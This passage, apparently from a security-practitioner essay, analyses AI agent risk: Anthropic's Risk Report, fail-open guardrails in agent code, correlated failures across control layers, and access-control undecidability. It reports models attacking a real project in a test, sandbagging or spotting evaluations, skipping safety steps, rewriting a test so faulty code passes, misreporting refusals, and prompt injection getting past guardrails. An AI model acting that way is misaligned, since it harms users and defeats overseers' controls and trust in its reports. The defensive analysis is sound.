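Mistakes and prompt injection are common enough to measure. The likelihood that a model will cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims is much harder to estimate, because no such catastrophe has happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that this risk was low for the company's models as of July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the previous rating was "very low".

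METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on alignment training and safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

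The reason for a low estimate matters because it determines how long the estimate will last. For a model to cause a catastrophe deliberately, it has to try, it has to be capable of succeeding, and the safeguards have to fail to stop it:

chance of harm = chance it tries × chance it is capable × chance nothing stops it,

where each chance assumes that the earlier conditions have been met. Suppose the evidence can show only that the first is below 1 in 10 and the last is below 1 in 2. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being capable, the risk is below 1 in 20,000. If a later model has a 1 in 2 chance of being capable, the limit rises to 1 in 40, although the evidence about its aims and the safeguards is as good as before. The numbers are invented, but they show why limited capability can support a low estimate today and offer no reassurance about the next model.

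That change may come quickly. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR researchers who spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data estimated in November that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In another review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

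A good record with earlier models is limited evidence about how a new one will behave. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had used it for weeks without a major incident. But Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in the capabilities and tendencies of larger models as a limitation of its August report. Models can already differ greatly in their tendencies. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with some safeguards switched off, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Using any of those three models to estimate how often Mythos 5 would start the attack would have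 given a figure that was far too low.

Testing each new model would be the natural remedy, but a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. They might also underperform on purpose when researchers measure dangerous capabilities. This would make them look less capable than they are, and limited capability was METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk was low.

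Some arguments from likelihood still hold as models improve. More capable models make fewer obvious errors, and the injection tests suggest that newer ones are harder to fool, so a company worried mainly about mistakes and hidden instructions may be justified in giving them more freedom. Anthropic warns that such models are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. If a model might do this deliberately, a low estimate of risk will increasingly need evidence that it won't try or that the safeguards would stop it. METR found those parts of Anthropic's case the least convincing.

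## Whether controls built to deny on failure do so

A control documented as fail-closed can still let requests through when it fails. Reading the code may not reveal the problem, because the fault may be a check that was never written. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore separately worked out what each piece of code should check and what it did check. They examined 40 popular open-source agent systems and found 496 call sites, where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. The model picks the next tool at some call sites and judges whether an action is allowed at others.

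### Comparing what code should check with what it does

For each call site, one AI agent read the code and described its job but not how the program did it. A second agent saw only that description and listed the constraints the job needed. For each constraint, it had to give an example of a failure that would happen without it, and the constraint could not reject legitimate results. A third agent saw only the code and listed the constraints it enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Weng and colleagues call these lists the expected and implemented contracts, and kept them separate because someone who reads the code first tends to miss the constraints it leaves out.

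Three of the researchers checked the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments. The descriptions could still have carried over assumptions from the code. Reviewers flagged 48 for this, but excluding them changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. The expected contract still depends on judgment, and other analysts might have chosen slightly different constraints.

| Measure | Result |
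|---|---|
| Call sites with code checks both before and after the call | 82% |
| Expected constraints not fully met | 63% |
| Call sites that met their whole expected contract | 5.3% (26 of 492) |
| Gaps due to "fail-open handling" | 146 of 1,697 |

The 5.3% figure sounds worse than it is, because a call site that misses a single constraint fails the whole contract. A typical job had four constraints. If each had an independent 37% chance of being met, only about 2% of jobs would meet all four. Also, many of the constraints, such as rejecting an empty summary, concern quality and have little to do with security.

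The 63% figure is more informative. In most of these gaps, the program did check the right property, but only for some values or on some paths. Programs often checked whether a reply had the right format without checking whether the proposed action was one they had offered. They also had more constraints for recovery than for refusal. Weng and colleagues counted 479 that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that compare a reply with a list or range of permitted values.

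"Fail-open handling" in the table means that a program replaced an invalid reply with a default or passed a failure on as a normal result. This covers more than letting a forbidden action through. For example, it includes JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant that withholds action by default, calling no tool unless the reply contains "yes". Only some of the 146 gaps are therefore broken permission checks.

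### Checks that could not refuse

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model should answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty, the program can't parse it, or the request to the model fails, the check returns "allow". Five of the check's six return paths allow the call.

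Later in the program, two guards refuse the call if a safety check raises an error. This check returns an ordinary "allow" whenever it fails, so it never triggers them. Gemini CLI therefore fails open here, though someone who reviewed only the guards would conclude that it fails closed.

Gemini CLI can also lose an administrator's policy before any policy check runs. According to its documentation, *Policy engine*, rules that an administrator puts in a protected directory override everyone else's, but the program ignores them if the directory fails its security checks. These checks are meant to stop an ordinary user from planting rules with an administrator's authority, so it makes sense to ignore rules from a directory that fails them. But a mistake in the directory's permissions could then remove the administrator's real bans. Refusing to start would avoid both problems but cause an outage.

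Other programs fail closed for one fault and open for another. STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles, prompts a model to judge whether a topic is appropriate and to reply with exactly "Yes." or "No." It rejects the topic if the reply begins with "No" or if the code raises an error. It approves the topic after any other reply, including a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer. A tester who only cut the connection to the model would probably conclude that STORM fails closed.

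An attacker's content led Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, to propose a harmful click. Skyvern's policy engine denied the click in every run, but the code that performs clicks never reads the engine's decision, and the attack succeeded in four of five runs. Some products deliberately don't enforce such decisions until an administrator changes a setting. Cisco AI Defense's *Gemini CLI*, a setup guide for connecting a guardrail to Google's agent, gives "observe" as the default mode, and the guardrail blocks nothing until someone selects "action". A separate setting determines whether the guardrail fails open or closed, but "closed" would presumably make little difference in "observe" mode.

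Designers may also choose to fail open and say so. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added simple rule checks, called gates, to an airline customer-service agent. The gates blocked actions such as cancelling an ineligible booking, and raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%. The researchers let an action go ahead if a gate's own code raises an error, because they wanted to avoid new wrongful refusals. Without the gates, 78% of the agent's observed failures produced no tool error. A forbidden cancellation that got past a crashed gate would therefore probably look like a success, apart from the gate's error in the log.

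### How much fail-open handling helps attackers

Weng and colleagues also asked which gaps an attacker could use. They traced possible bad replies to the code that would act on them, then checked whether enforcing each missing constraint would break the attack. The table compares fail-open handling with unvalidated actions, where a program runs whatever action the model proposes without checking that it was among those offered.

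| | Fail-open handling | Unvalidated actions |
|---|---|---|
| All gaps | 146 | 138 |
| Gaps on an output that an attack could use | 23 | 26 |
| Enforcing the constraint would stop the attack | 0 | 19 |
| Enforcing the constraint would only narrow the attack | 1 | 4 |

Fixing all 146 cases of fail-open handling would have narrowed only one of the attacks the researchers identified and would not have fully stopped any. In the other 22 cases where an attack was possible, the missing constraint played no part. An attacker who can make the model return a valid but harmful reply does not need to cause a failure. A developer with limited time would do better to start with the unvalidated actions.

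The result does not show that failing open is harmless. Weng and colleagues considered attackers who control text that the model reads, and models that make mistakes on their own, but not attackers who overload the service behind a safety check. They also excluded gaps that appear only under non-default settings. That rule would exclude Gemini CLI's optional check, even though an organisation that turns the check on presumably means to rely on it. Finally, a backup control that fails open does no damage until another control fails, so a search for complete attacks through one gap will tend to miss the importance of that failure.

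### What happens when a program acts on a warning

Skyvern's problem, that nothing acts on a refusal, is common in agents that review their own plans. In these agents, a model writes and reviews a plan, and a control program carries it out. Developers added the review to improve the quality of the work, so the program logs any safety warning and continues. In September, Wang (2026) measured the effect of ignoring these warnings in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* by planting a harmful step in the plan and changing only whether a warning stopped the run.

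The attack succeeded in 48.3% of 203 runs when the program ignored warnings and in 10.8% of 194 runs when it stopped on a warning. These runs included open-weight models, which anyone can download. In separate tests on five commercial models, stopping on a warning reduced attack success rates from between 26% and 58% to 2% or less. It interrupted at most 2% of harmless tasks.

Many of the attacks that still succeeded did so because the program couldn't parse the warning, so the stopping rule failed open. In a larger set of 200 tasks, this left Grok-4.3 with a 31.7% attack success rate even with stopping switched on. Wang trained a small model to interpret unclear reviews, which cut attack success on them from 15.0% with fixed rules to 0.7%. For one kind of unclear review, though, the trained model also stopped every harmless task.

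Wang's attacker was unusually powerful because it could write directly into the agent's plan and put the harmful step back after each revision. When the harmful instructions came through a tool's output, as in most prompt injection, the attack's success rate was only 1.8% without stopping and 0.9% with stopping.

Wang also offers a formula. If p<sub>d</sub> is the chance that the review detects the harmful step and p<sub>e</sub> is the chance that the program then stops, the attack should succeed at a rate of at least

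1 − p<sub>d</sub> × p<sub>e</sub>.

With Wang's detection rate of about 71%, the formula predicts near-certain success when the program ignores warnings and at least 29% success when it always stops. Both measured success rates were much lower, partly because agents sometimes abandoned the harmful plan on their own. The comparison between the two sets of runs is better evidence than the formula.

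Agents also ignored warnings when nobody was attacking them. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), tools sometimes returned wrong counts without reporting an error. When a check flagged a count as wrong, agents reported it anyway in 77.4% of runs. With no guard, they gave wrong counts in 74.0% of faulty runs. This fell to 1.7% when the surrounding program withheld flagged values, and accuracy in runs without faults stayed at 84.9%.

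An agent may even work around a broken control. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that required a safety step, such as scanning a file before uploading it or making a backup before changing it. They then made the scanning or backup service fail. In 41 of 249 runs with these targeted faults, the agent carried on without the protection after the failure. Including runs with random faults, this happened 50 times, and in 39 of those cases the agent still completed the task, so the user would have seen a success. But agents also went without protection in about a third of the runs with no faults, so service failures don't explain every unprotected run.

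Ma and colleagues then had a separate program refuse any upload or change that lacked its safety step. None of 576 runs with this enforcement lost protection, compared with 97 of the 288 runs scheduled without it. How much enforcement reduced task completion depended on the model. With the safety services failing, GPT-4o mini finished only 9 of 35 tasks when the program just blocked it, but 21 of 33 when the program also listed what was missing and suggested safe alternatives. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer models may recover better. DeepSeek Flash, one of the newer models tested, kept its protection in all 36 runs with targeted faults even without enforcement.

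### When a rule drops out of the model's context

Some rules exist only as written instructions. Weng and colleagues found that, for 67% of the constraints in programs' prompts, the program only asked the model to comply and never checked that it had. Such a rule can work only if the model receives it. Before each action, a program assembles the text the model will read, called its context, and may drop or summarise older material to make it fit. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent told not to delete release files unless a verification step has succeeded. After many log entries and comments, the program may discard that rule as old conversation, or reduce it to advice to clean up when appropriate. This is equivalent to a policy failing to load, and by default the agent carries on.

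Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two agent toolkits, AutoGen and OpenHands, while varying how much of the available space the history took up. Rules in the protected part of the context, such as the system prompt, survived at every level tested. When the rules were in an ordinary early message instead, two of OpenHands' methods for shortening the history kept them in every case at 75% of the space, but had lost or weakened all of them by 100%. One of AutoGen's methods kept only 15% of them when the history took up half the space, and none at 75%.

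A program can avoid running with missing rules by checking, before it calls the model, that every applicable rule fits, and refusing to continue if one doesn't. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases. In many of them, the rules were too long for the space set aside. A program that copied in as many applicable rules as it could went ahead with an incomplete set in 25 cases. With the check added, it refused in all 25.

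It is unclear how often this causes harm in practice. The recorded histories originally filled at most about 11% of the available space, so the overflow was artificial. In a separate test of 90 runs, no model proposed an unsafe action. But the rule was missing or damaged in only 20 of those runs, and the tool descriptions contained hints about it in all 90. No unsafe actions in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as about 14%.

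### Mishandled errors before AI agents

Programmers were making similar mistakes long before they built agents. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines 198 failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost access or data. In 92% of those 48, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it badly.

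The programmers had anticipated nearly all of these errors, much as the developers in Weng and colleagues' study had usually written some kind of check. Their error handlers were the weak point. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the handler did nothing or only wrote to a log. In one case, an error interrupted the database HBase while it was splitting a large table. HBase had already removed the old table's records but had not created the new ones. The handler only logged the error, and the data was lost.

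Another 8% of the catastrophic failures came from error handlers that shut the system down unnecessarily. In the storage system HDFS, a handler was supposed to shut a machine down only if its software version was incompatible. It did so for any error, so a brief fault brought down every storage machine. A developer who makes every error handler refuse or exit, without considering what has failed, risks the same result.

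These figures describe failures that got past testing, so they don't show what share of all error handlers are faulty. The study also covers outages and lost data, so it provides little evidence about unauthorised access. Its most useful finding for fail-closed design is that simple tests of the error handlers would have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each handler and working out what would trigger it, because random faults may never produce the rare conditions in which it runs.

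### Breaking the policy on purpose

The same approach works for an agent's controls. A tester can delete, corrupt or delay the policy, then check whether the action happened. The following pseudocode uses an upload that the policy normally permits.

```
function upload_arrived(fault):
    restore a clean copy of the system
    apply(fault)
    start the system
    marker = new random text
    send the enforcement point a request to upload marker
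    wait until every deadline and retry has passed
    return (marker is in the receiving server's log)

expect upload_arrived(NO_FAULT)         == true
expect upload_arrived(POLICY_DELETED)   == false
expect upload_arrived(POLICY_CORRUPTED) == false
expect upload_arrived(POLICY_DELAYED)   == false
```

The test sends the request straight to the enforcement point because a model might decline to make it, which would hide a broken control. In Weng and colleagues' tests, 22 of 60 exploitable weaknesses never led to a successful attack, 15 of them because the model or the service running it declined to produce the harmful value. A different model might not decline. A separate test with the whole agent can still show whether it works around a refusal, as Ma and colleagues' agents did.

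The run with no fault matters because a system that blocks everything would pass the other three runs. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives an example from OpenShell, software that restricts what an agent can reach. OpenShell's strict setting stopped an agent from sending a planted secret to an outside server, but also stopped the agent's harmless uploads. Those uploads ended in connection errors and left no receipt from the receiving server, but the agent still wrote its summary file on its own machine. A tester who looked only for that file would have missed the failure. The agent's own report is also unreliable, since an agent can say it refused an action after carrying it out.

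Systems that fall back on a last-known-good policy need a slightly different test. When the tester deletes the current policy, the saved copy should stay in force, so the upload should still arrive and the system should still refuse any action the saved copy bans. The tester then deletes the saved copy too, or lets it expire, and the system should now refuse the upload. In the delay test, the engine should eventually return "allow", so the tester can check that a late approval doesn't release an action the system has already refused.

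The tester should repeat the faults while the system is running, since a control may fail closed at startup but open during a later update, as Claude Code's strictest setting does. Several failures in a row are also worth testing. When Ma and colleagues raised the number of consecutive failures from one to three, DeepSeek V4 Pro abandoned its protection in 20 of 36 runs, up from 7. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) suggests further faults, including partial replies, misformatted data and outdated saved results.

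Finally, the agent must not be able to change the tests. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was given a permission check that wrongly granted unknown users administrator rights, and a test that correctly failed as a result. It could edit the test but not the faulty code. In two runs without notes from earlier work, it left the test alone and reported the fault. In two others, it had a note, based on ten earlier repairs of outdated tests, to fix the test and leave the code unchanged. Both times it rewrote the test so that it passed when an unknown user could delete things.

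## Whether layers of control fail together

A control that fails open may do little damage if another layer catches what it lets through. How often that happens depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If they all miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing.

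Most real systems fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, illustrate the problem with two pressure sensors connected to the same tap on a pipe. Either sensor can break by itself, but if solids plug the tap, neither can detect high pressure. The model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. If n layers each miss a share p of attacks, the share that gets through is roughly

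β × p + ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ.

For three layers with p = 10% and β = 5%, the common causes contribute 0.5% and the independent misses about 0.09%. The total is about 0.6%, six times the figure for fully independent layers. A fourth layer would reduce it only to 0.51%, and no number of layers could bring it below 0.5%. Reducing β to 1% would lower the total for three layers to 0.2%. *SAGE* (2026), a design for guardrails around generative AI, derives a similar limit on what extra layers can guarantee.

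The model is crude because a real common cause might disable two layers and spare the third. β is also hard to estimate. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has a checklist of 37 questions that gives values of β from 0.5% to 10%, depending on the component. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, critics find the checklist's scores somewhat arbitrary. It is also designed for industrial equipment, so its range may be far too low for language models.

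### When the layers depend on one component

Now suppose the three layers are otherwise independent but load their rules through one server, which is down 1% of the time. If they fail open, every attack that arrives during an outage gets through, along with 0.1% of the others:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%.

| Situation | Attacks that get through | Requests refused because of the outage |
|---|---|---|
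| Independent layers, no shared server | 0.1% | None |
| Shared server, layers fail open | 1.1% | None |
| Shared server, layers fail closed | 0.1% | 1% |
| Attacker takes the server down, layers fail open | 100% | None |
| Attacker takes the server down, layers fail closed | None | All, until someone restores the server |

With a server that works 99% of the time, the fail-open system is therefore eleven times worse than it would be if its layers failed independently, and an attacker who can take the server down at will can remove all of its protection. If the layers fail closed, the shared fault causes an outage instead, which can also be harmful, as it was for Google's customers when Service Control crashed.

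Failing closed does not help if all three layers work normally but make the same mistake. For example, three classifiers trained on the same examples might all miss an unfamiliar attack.

### Separately written programs

Engineers once hoped to avoid common failures by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked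 reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the approximately 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

About half the faults affected more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked up the same mistakes from their classmates. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might just be harder than others.

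The experiment covered one small program, and the researchers did not conclude that using several versions was useless. It is also only a partial analogy for layers of control, because a sandbox and a classifier do different jobs. The analogy is closest for a set of models that all judge whether an action is harmful.

### Rules and model judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested both kinds of combination on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which the controls should have blocked. One control was a list of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The table shows two of the pairs.

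| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

A third Claude judge caught only three of the 29 actions that the other two both missed. The beta-factor model gives the 5.2% figure if β is about 46%. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, reach a similar figure from another group of model judges, though they treat it as indicative. With β at 46%, three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would let about 4.6% through.

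Two layers are independent if each does as well on the attacks the other misses as it does on attacks in general. Yang's data allow a version of this comparison. The three Claude judges together missed 32 harmful actions, if referring an action to a person counts as a miss. The rules caught 86% of all the harmful actions and 28 of these 32, or 88%. A judge from OpenAI caught 90% of all the harmful actions but only 13 of the 32, or 41%, so it added less than half as much to the Claude judges as the rules did.

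Yang lacked full records of how the OpenAI judge was run, but a better-documented judge from DeepSeek also shared many of its misses with the Claude judges. Changing the model may help more in other tasks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that reviewers using the same model overlapped in 52% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for reviewers using different models.

The mistakes of better models are not necessarily more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

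Hossain and colleagues also tested a panel of ten judges, built from five smaller models with two prompts each. They estimated how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ten judges and ρ = 0.21, the panel was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that to five. The formula describes how much information the votes contain, so it does not give the share of attacks that a panel would miss.

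Yang's results do not show that rules and models always fail independently. The rules covered cloud services poorly and missed 53% of the harmful actions involving them. On a set of risky commands from another research team, the misses of the rules and the judges were about halfway between independent and fully shared. No attacker adapted to the controls in any of these tests. Someone who knows the rules' patterns can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judges to stop it.

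### Techniques that share a weakness

A model's training is also a layer, and developers often combine several techniques to make a model safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven such techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail.

Three of the techniques fit easily into current training methods. In these, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another model's ratings, or on guidance from a supervisor weaker than the model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The table shows which of these techniques each condition could undermine.

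| Condition | Ratings and weaker supervisors | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept much extra cost | No | Unclear | No |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves suddenly | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model learns early to fake good behaviour | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | Yes, except human ratings | Yes | No |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | No |
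| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model applies its safety training in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three techniques in the first group share five weaknesses, so using all of them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better because the only definite weakness they share is dangerous generalisation from training. Dung and Mai also considered two approaches with few weaknesses but high costs. One is to build a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and the other is to have people break every hard task into simpler parts for AI systems to solve.

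Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is best read as a list of possible common causes of failure. Two techniques that share a weakness may not fail at the same time, and the table gives every condition equal weight. Some entries are also uncertain. For the approach that breaks tasks into parts, Dung and Mai rule out deception and collusion as weaknesses in the table, but write in the text that the AI systems involved may be prone to both.

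### What an agent's layers have in common

The most obvious shared cause of failure in an agent system is using one model family as both worker and judge. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of an invoice-checking agent that reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions to ignore a problem. If a second agent from the same model family reads the note, it will probably follow the instructions too. Layers can also share an assumption, as the defences that relied on the user's intent did in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

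Layers can also fail together because they share a configuration source. One file may contain the permission rules, the sandbox settings and the instructions for a classifier, so a mistake in it can weaken all three. An attacker may also supply the file. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and ran a command that an attacker had put in those settings. It now reads such settings only after the user has agreed to trust the folder.

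Separate checks can also depend on the same outside service. If two checks like the optional one in Gemini CLI used the same model service, an outage of that service would make both fail open.

Shared credentials can be just as damaging. If one administrator's password can change the policy, turn off the sandbox and delete the logs, anyone who steals it can defeat three layers. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine where it runs code. The virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, and cancelling that token does not affect the user's own login.

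Sometimes one layer can switch another off. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command must run inside it, so a tired user who approves an exception can defeat both the approval step and the sandbox with one click. Anthropic's first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, with no outside process that could grant exceptions. But four of the six main mechanisms isolating that virtual machine depend on the operating system inside it. If the agent gained full control of that operating system, only the other two would be sure to hold.

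### Imperfect layers and layers that interfere

Partly dependent layers can still reduce risk a great deal. With β at 5%, three layers let through 0.6% of attacks, compared with 10% for a single layer. Even Yang's two Claude judges, which shared many of their misses, together let through about half as many harmful actions as either did alone.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and found a similar benefit. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. But when they took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131.

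Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program. It failed 10,469 tests, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173 failures. Voting helped much less with faults that the programs shared. Many programs used the wrong circle in a geometry calculation, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 tests. Over half of the programs failed no tests, so finding a good program might have worked as well as combining three. Voting also differs from layered control, where a single refusal can stop an action.

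When each layer can refuse an action on its own, adding a layer can't let more attacks through, as long as it doesn't change the existing layers. But it can make the system refuse more harmless requests. If three layers each refuse 1% of harmless requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they refuse about 3%.

Anthropic's virtual machine for Cowork shows how a new layer can weaken an existing one. To limit what a compromised agent could reach, it hid everything on the computer except the folders the user had chosen to share. But it also prevented endpoint detection software, which companies install to look for suspicious activity on their computers, from inspecting what happened inside the virtual machine. The software could detect only that the virtual machine was running. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the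 same as live monitoring.

The virtual machine may still be worth having because it protects the rest of the computer. But the shared folders remain exposed, and an attack on them could go on for longer without live monitoring. If a company's detection software catches 90% of attacks by ordinary programs, the company can't use that figure for an agent inside the virtual machine, where the software can monitor much less activity. Multiplying the two layers' separate miss rates would overstate the protection even if neither layer had malfunctioned.

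### What evidence of independence would look like

An organisation could begin by listing what its layers share. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade how independent a reviewer is from the AI system it reviews, on a scale from 0 to 3. A reviewer that shares the system's model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting gets a 0. One with a different model family, developer and set of tools gets a 2. A 3 requires either a group of models from different developers that share no trained component with the system, or a fixed rule-based check that anyone can reproduce and that receives its data by a separate route.

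If a supplier won't disclose what its product uses, the grade can't exceed 1, because "unknown is not independent". The list of what a product uses should also include the rules and safeguards actually loaded, since a product may load fewer than its documentation describes without warning. Even a complete list can't prove independence, as Knight and Leveson's students wrote their programs separately and still made the same mistakes.

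The next step is to run the same attacks through every layer and count the attacks that all of them miss. Testing each layer alone can be misleading, because a layer's value depends on what it catches after the others have failed. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule list's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

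Measuring rare joint misses requires a large test. To be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of attacks get past three layers, a tester would need about 3,000 representative attacks without a single joint miss. Yang had 560 harmful actions and could not establish that the rules and judges were independent, even though their joint misses were close to the predicted number. Every pairing of the rules with a judge passed one of Yang's statistical tests, but a pair of judges that clearly shared errors also passed, so Yang rejected the test as evidence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

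Shared components are easier to test. An engineer can disable the rule server, the model service and the login system one at a time, and count how many layers still refuse a forbidden action. Testers should also check whether monitoring still covers the agent when the sandbox is on, and let an attacker study the whole system and adapt to it.

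## Whether the worst outcome can be known and bounded in advance

Even if an organisation knows how often its layers fail together, it still has to work out how much harm would follow. The permission method does this by listing an agent's permissions and adding whatever each one unlocks until nothing new appears. This process must end if the number of permissions is fixed. But many agents can create files, accounts, keys and other agents. Each new item can hold permissions and pass them on, so the list may never stop growing.

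### Why no procedure works for every system

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described access control as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and permissions in the cells. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain permissions are present, then adds or deletes permissions, or creates or removes a row or column. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every system of this kind, whether some sequence of commands could put a given permission into a cell that did not already contain it.

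Small cases can be easy to settle by hand. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Alice owns a file that nobody has permission to read. These are the commands that matter:

```
create(x, f):           x becomes the owner of a new file f
transfer(x, y, f):      if x owns f, y becomes the owner instead
grant_read(x, y, f):    if x owns f and x can read f, y can read f
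```

Ownership can spread, but nobody will ever be able to read the file. Only the last command adds permission to read, and it works only for someone who already has that permission. If the designer adds a command that lets owners give themselves permission to read, anyone Alice transfers the file to can read it.

The general proof uses Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Harrison and colleagues showed how to imitate any such machine with access-control commands. Each square of the tape becomes a user, and the symbol on it becomes a permission that user holds. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user. One permission appears only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so none can predict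 for every access-control system whether the permission will appear.

The result does not rule out answers for particular systems, such as the one with Alice's file. Real computers also have limited memory, so the question is answerable in principle. But Harrison and colleagues showed that it remains very hard even if no command can create anything. The time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. Tripunitara and Li later corrected two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but the main result stands.

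A designer often doesn't need an exact answer. The pessimistic estimate, which assumes that every program will cooperate with the attacker, is enough if it rules out access to the customer database. If it doesn't, the designer can remove permissions until it does. Harrison and colleagues had to consider arbitrary systems, but a designer can choose one that is easy to analyse.

### Systems that are simple enough to analyse

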